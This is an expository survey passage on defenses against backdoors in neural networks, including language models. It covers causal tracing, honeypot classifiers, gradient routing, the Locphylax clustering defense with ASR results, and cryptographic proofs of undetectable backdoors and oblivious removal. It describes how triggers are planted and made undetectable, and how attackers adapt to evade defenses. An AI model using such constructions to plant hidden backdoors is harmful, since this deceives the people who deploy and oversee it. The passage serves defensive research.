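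One reason is that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

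Facts resemble backdoors in that a short string of tokens produces a particular output. Some attackers plant backdoors with fact-editing methods. *Backdoor Collapse* describes attacks that change a weight matrix so that the trigger's internal representation produces the attacker's output. A defender wants to erase this link rather than replace it. Hase and colleagues tested a similar edit on facts, making the true answer less likely, and tracing was again almost no help in predicting whether the edit would succeed.

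Location matters more for pruning than for ROME. ROME computes new weights, which can override a signal from elsewhere in the network. Pruning can only remove components, so it has to remove one that the attack needs. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues found that better localization of planted neurons generally led to better repair of image classifiers.

### Choosing the location in advance

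A defender who controls training can avoid the search by making the backdoor form where they choose. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, did this for pretrained language models that a user fine-tunes on possibly poisoned data. They first froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. The classifiers on the lowest layers quickly learned the poisoned examples but did poorly on clean ones. A trigger word or an unusual style is already detectable in those layers, whereas the sentiment of a film review depends on meaning, which the model computes in higher layers.

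They therefore attached an extra classifier, the honeypot, to layer 1. Its loss for an example is

$$\ell_{\text{honeypot}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where p is the probability it gives to the example's label and q is 0.5. The gradient of this loss is the usual one multiplied by p^q. An example with p at 0.81 therefore gets a factor of 0.9, and one with p at 0.04 a factor of 0.2, so the honeypot concentrates on what it already finds easy, which is mostly the poisoned examples.

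The main classifier skips examples that the honeypot has learned well. For each example, the method divides the honeypot's loss by the main classifier's recent average loss and ignores the example if the ratio is below 0.1. If the main classifier's average loss is 0.7, it skips an example on which the honeypot's loss is 0.02, because the ratio is about 0.03, but trains as usual on one where the honeypot's loss is 0.6. After training, the user discards the honeypot.

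On a set of film-review sentences, every attack had a success rate of 100% without a defense. The honeypot cut this to 7% for a trigger word, 8% for a trigger sentence, 21% for a biblical style and 23% for a particular sentence structure, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. With the best of five other defenses, the rates were 16%, 52%, 61% and 59%. Against trigger words, the honeypot kept the success rate below 10% when attached to any layer from 0 to 3, but the rate rose when the honeypot was attached to layers 4 to 6.

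An attacker can try to make the poisoned examples harder for the honeypot to learn. Tang and colleagues used fewer poisoned examples, labeled half of them correctly, and showed only part of the trigger during training, much as Adap-Blend does with images. Together, these changes raised the attack success rate to only 25%.

The honeypot seems to work more by screening the training data than by containing the backdoor. The lower layers could represent the trigger before fine-tuning, and presumably they still can after the honeypot is removed. But the main classifier has hardly trained on the examples that link the trigger to the attacker's label.

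Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control the location more directly. In ordinary training, the gradient for a unit v is a sum of contributions from the units u that it feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α, which can differ between training examples z:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

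When every α is 1, training is unchanged. If α is zero outside a chosen region, the example updates only that region, although the whole network still computes the prediction.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of a language model's residual stream. That coordinate came to represent California and related words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". Ordinary training does little to keep a transformer's features in their own coordinates, but a defender can change the training to encourage this.

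One method removes an ability by adding spare neurons to a network, routing the unwanted examples to those neurons during training, deleting the neurons, and then training briefly on acceptable data. In a test on a small model of children's stories, the unwanted examples were stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labeled, the method removed the ability better than leaving out the labeled ones and training on the rest. If every unwanted story was labeled, however, leaving them all out produced the model that best withstood retraining.

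Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. The spare neurons also respond to unlabeled forest stories and help predict them, so the other neurons have less to learn. A Narcissus trigger limits learning in a similar way, because the network already predicts the label with fairly high confidence.

Absorption would be very useful against backdoors, because a defender who had found some of the poisoned examples could route those, and the remaining examples with the same trigger might end up in the same region. This is still a guess, since the main experiments concern ordinary abilities. Routing also made the story model worse at the acceptable stories, and the effect grew as the experimenters routed more data. The results depend heavily on which data, region and values of α the user picks.

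The clearest sign that routing can keep an ability removed for longer comes from a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers and deleted those dimensions after training. They repaired the model briefly on ordinary text, then retrained it on two examples of the unwanted biology text. Its loss on such text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on ordinary text was 0.032 higher.

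A defender must control training to use either strategy. The honeypot must be in place while the model learns from the poisoned data, and the language models in the routing experiments were trained from scratch. A victim who adopts a model that already contains a backdoor can use neither strategy.

### Gathering unknown backdoors with known ones

*Backdoor Collapse* proposes a method for that victim, who needs the model's weights, some clean data and enough computing power to fine-tune. The method, called Locphylax, begins by adding two more backdoors. The defender chooses both triggers and trains the model to answer them with a harmless fixed phrase, "What can I say". During this training, an extra loss pulls the last-layer activations h of the two groups together:

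$$\mathcal L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in I_k}\|h_i-\mu_k\|^2+\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in I_1}\|h_i-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in I_2}\|h_i-\mu_1\|^2$$

I₁ and I₂ are the inputs with each trigger, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their average activations. The sum makes inputs with the same trigger more alike, and the other two terms bring the two triggers closer together. In the tests, inputs with the attacker's trigger joined the same cluster, and the model began to answer them with the harmless phrase too.

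The second stage fine-tunes the model on clean inputs and on inputs with the two known triggers, all paired with correct answers. If the unknown trigger now works like the known ones, unlearning those should disable it too. The table shows the average ASR for three triggers (a word, a phrase and a long passage) that the attacker planted by fine-tuning.

| Repair | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
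|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Fine-Mixing blends the suspect weights with those of the clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the result. Locphylax left average clean accuracy slightly higher than before the repair in all three models. It was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure, and the attack still succeeded 23% of the time. These figures are from right after the repair, so they don't show how quickly the old trigger could start working again.

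The evidence that the backdoors gather in one place is weaker than the evidence that they stop working. It comes partly from plots that project the last layer's activations into two dimensions, which can distort distances. Some convergence in the last layer is also unavoidable when all the triggers produce the same answer. In the middle layers, the triggers still followed different paths.

*Backdoor Collapse* also tests disabling a single attention head by forcing it to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. In a Qwen model with the trigger "Current year 2024", disabling one head in a critical layer cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 38% to 60%, depending on the head and on whether the trigger was the attacker's or one of the defender's. After the defender inserted its own backdoors, the critical layer for the attacker's trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where disabling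 one head cut that trigger's ASR by 94% on average.

The backdoor apparently depends on a fragile step in one layer, not on a particular head. Before the move, disabling the least important head for the attacker's trigger cut ASR by 39.8%, and disabling the most important cut it by 43.2%. If the heads' contributions were additive, at most two heads could account for 40% each. In another model, disabling a single head in layer 5 cut ASR by 97% on average across all the heads in that layer, so disabling nearly any one of them would have a similar effect. Running the same test on clean inputs would show whether disabling a head also disrupts the model in general. Locphylax doesn't use information about which heads these are.

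### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these strategies apply to backdoors that the attacker has not made mathematically hard to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can make a backdoor this hard to detect, using ideas from cryptography.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. Suppose a bank buys a network that approves loans. The attacker treats part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as its signature. Extra neurons check the signature and approve the loan if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no feasible amount of testing will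 find an application on which this network disagrees with the original network, which lacks the extra neurons. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is a standard assumption in cryptography.

Reading the weights doesn't help the bank find a working trigger either, but it might reveal the neurons that check signatures, which the bank could then delete. So a backdoor can be localized and easy to prune even if its trigger is infeasible to find. Retraining would be less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network, with one additional layer, so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

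The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosine units:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Honest training picks the vectors g_i at random and learns only the output weights w_i. The attacker does the same but picks the g_i from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that the dot product of a secret vector k with every g_i is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a turn and reverses its sign, so the network gives the opposite answer.

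The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as much of modern cryptography does. If they are, no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's network from an honestly trained one.

Every hidden neuron carries this backdoor and also does normal work. If a defender prunes half of them, k still reverses the signs of the rest, so the pruned network still changes its answer. Pruning rules such as those of ANP or CLP can't pick out anything useful to remove, because a rule that gave noticeably different results on backdoored and honest networks would itself be an efficient test for the backdoor.

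The theorem and a similar version for ReLU networks, which relies on a different assumption, cover only networks whose first layer stays random. They don't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in a deep network trained in the usual way. It's also an open question whether the hidden backdoor would survive further training of all the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

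Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can remove some backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

One of their methods applies when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender wants a prediction for an input x* but suspects that the attacker has tampered with the model's output there. The defender instead queries the model at two other points on a straight line through x* and extrapolates linearly from those outputs to x*. If the points are on the same side of x*, at distances 8 and 10, and the outputs are 26 and 30, the output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the prediction at x* is 10. The defender repeats this with new pairs of points and takes the median of the predictions.

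The defender chooses the two points so that each is individually a uniformly random input. A model that is accurate on average is accurate at most such points, wherever the attacker has tampered with it. Randomized smoothing lacks this advantage because it averages the model's outputs near x*. An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the whole neighborhood of x*, which is too small a share of all inputs to affect average accuracy.

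The basic method loses more precision as the number n of input variables grows. To guarantee an error of at most δ at x*, it needs a model whose error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs. With ten variables and δ = 1, that limit is 1/200.

Another method produces a complete clean model when inputs are random bit strings and the true labels depend mainly on a limited number of simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find these patterns, then estimates the weight of each from fresh, trustworthy data. Any accurate model leads to the same patterns, so the attacker cannot influence the result.

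Both methods require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labeled examples. The main assumption is that the task's true labels have the simple structure the method needs and that the attacker does not control them. Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about where the backdoor is or how the attacker built it, and the defender never looks at the weights.

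The two sets of theorems can apply to the same model. Suppose an attacker adds a signature check to a model that predicts a nearly linear quantity. No feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor, but the straight-line method gives predictions within its guaranteed error even on inputs with a valid signature, so a defender can remove the backdoor without detecting it. Conversely, someone who knew the secret vector k for the cosine network could show that every hidden neuron carries the backdoor, but would still have no set of neurons to prune.

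The 2024 theorems provide no comparable repair for image classifiers or language models. A linear rule connects the answer at one point to those at two others, but no such rule gives the label of a photograph from the labels of randomly chosen photographs.
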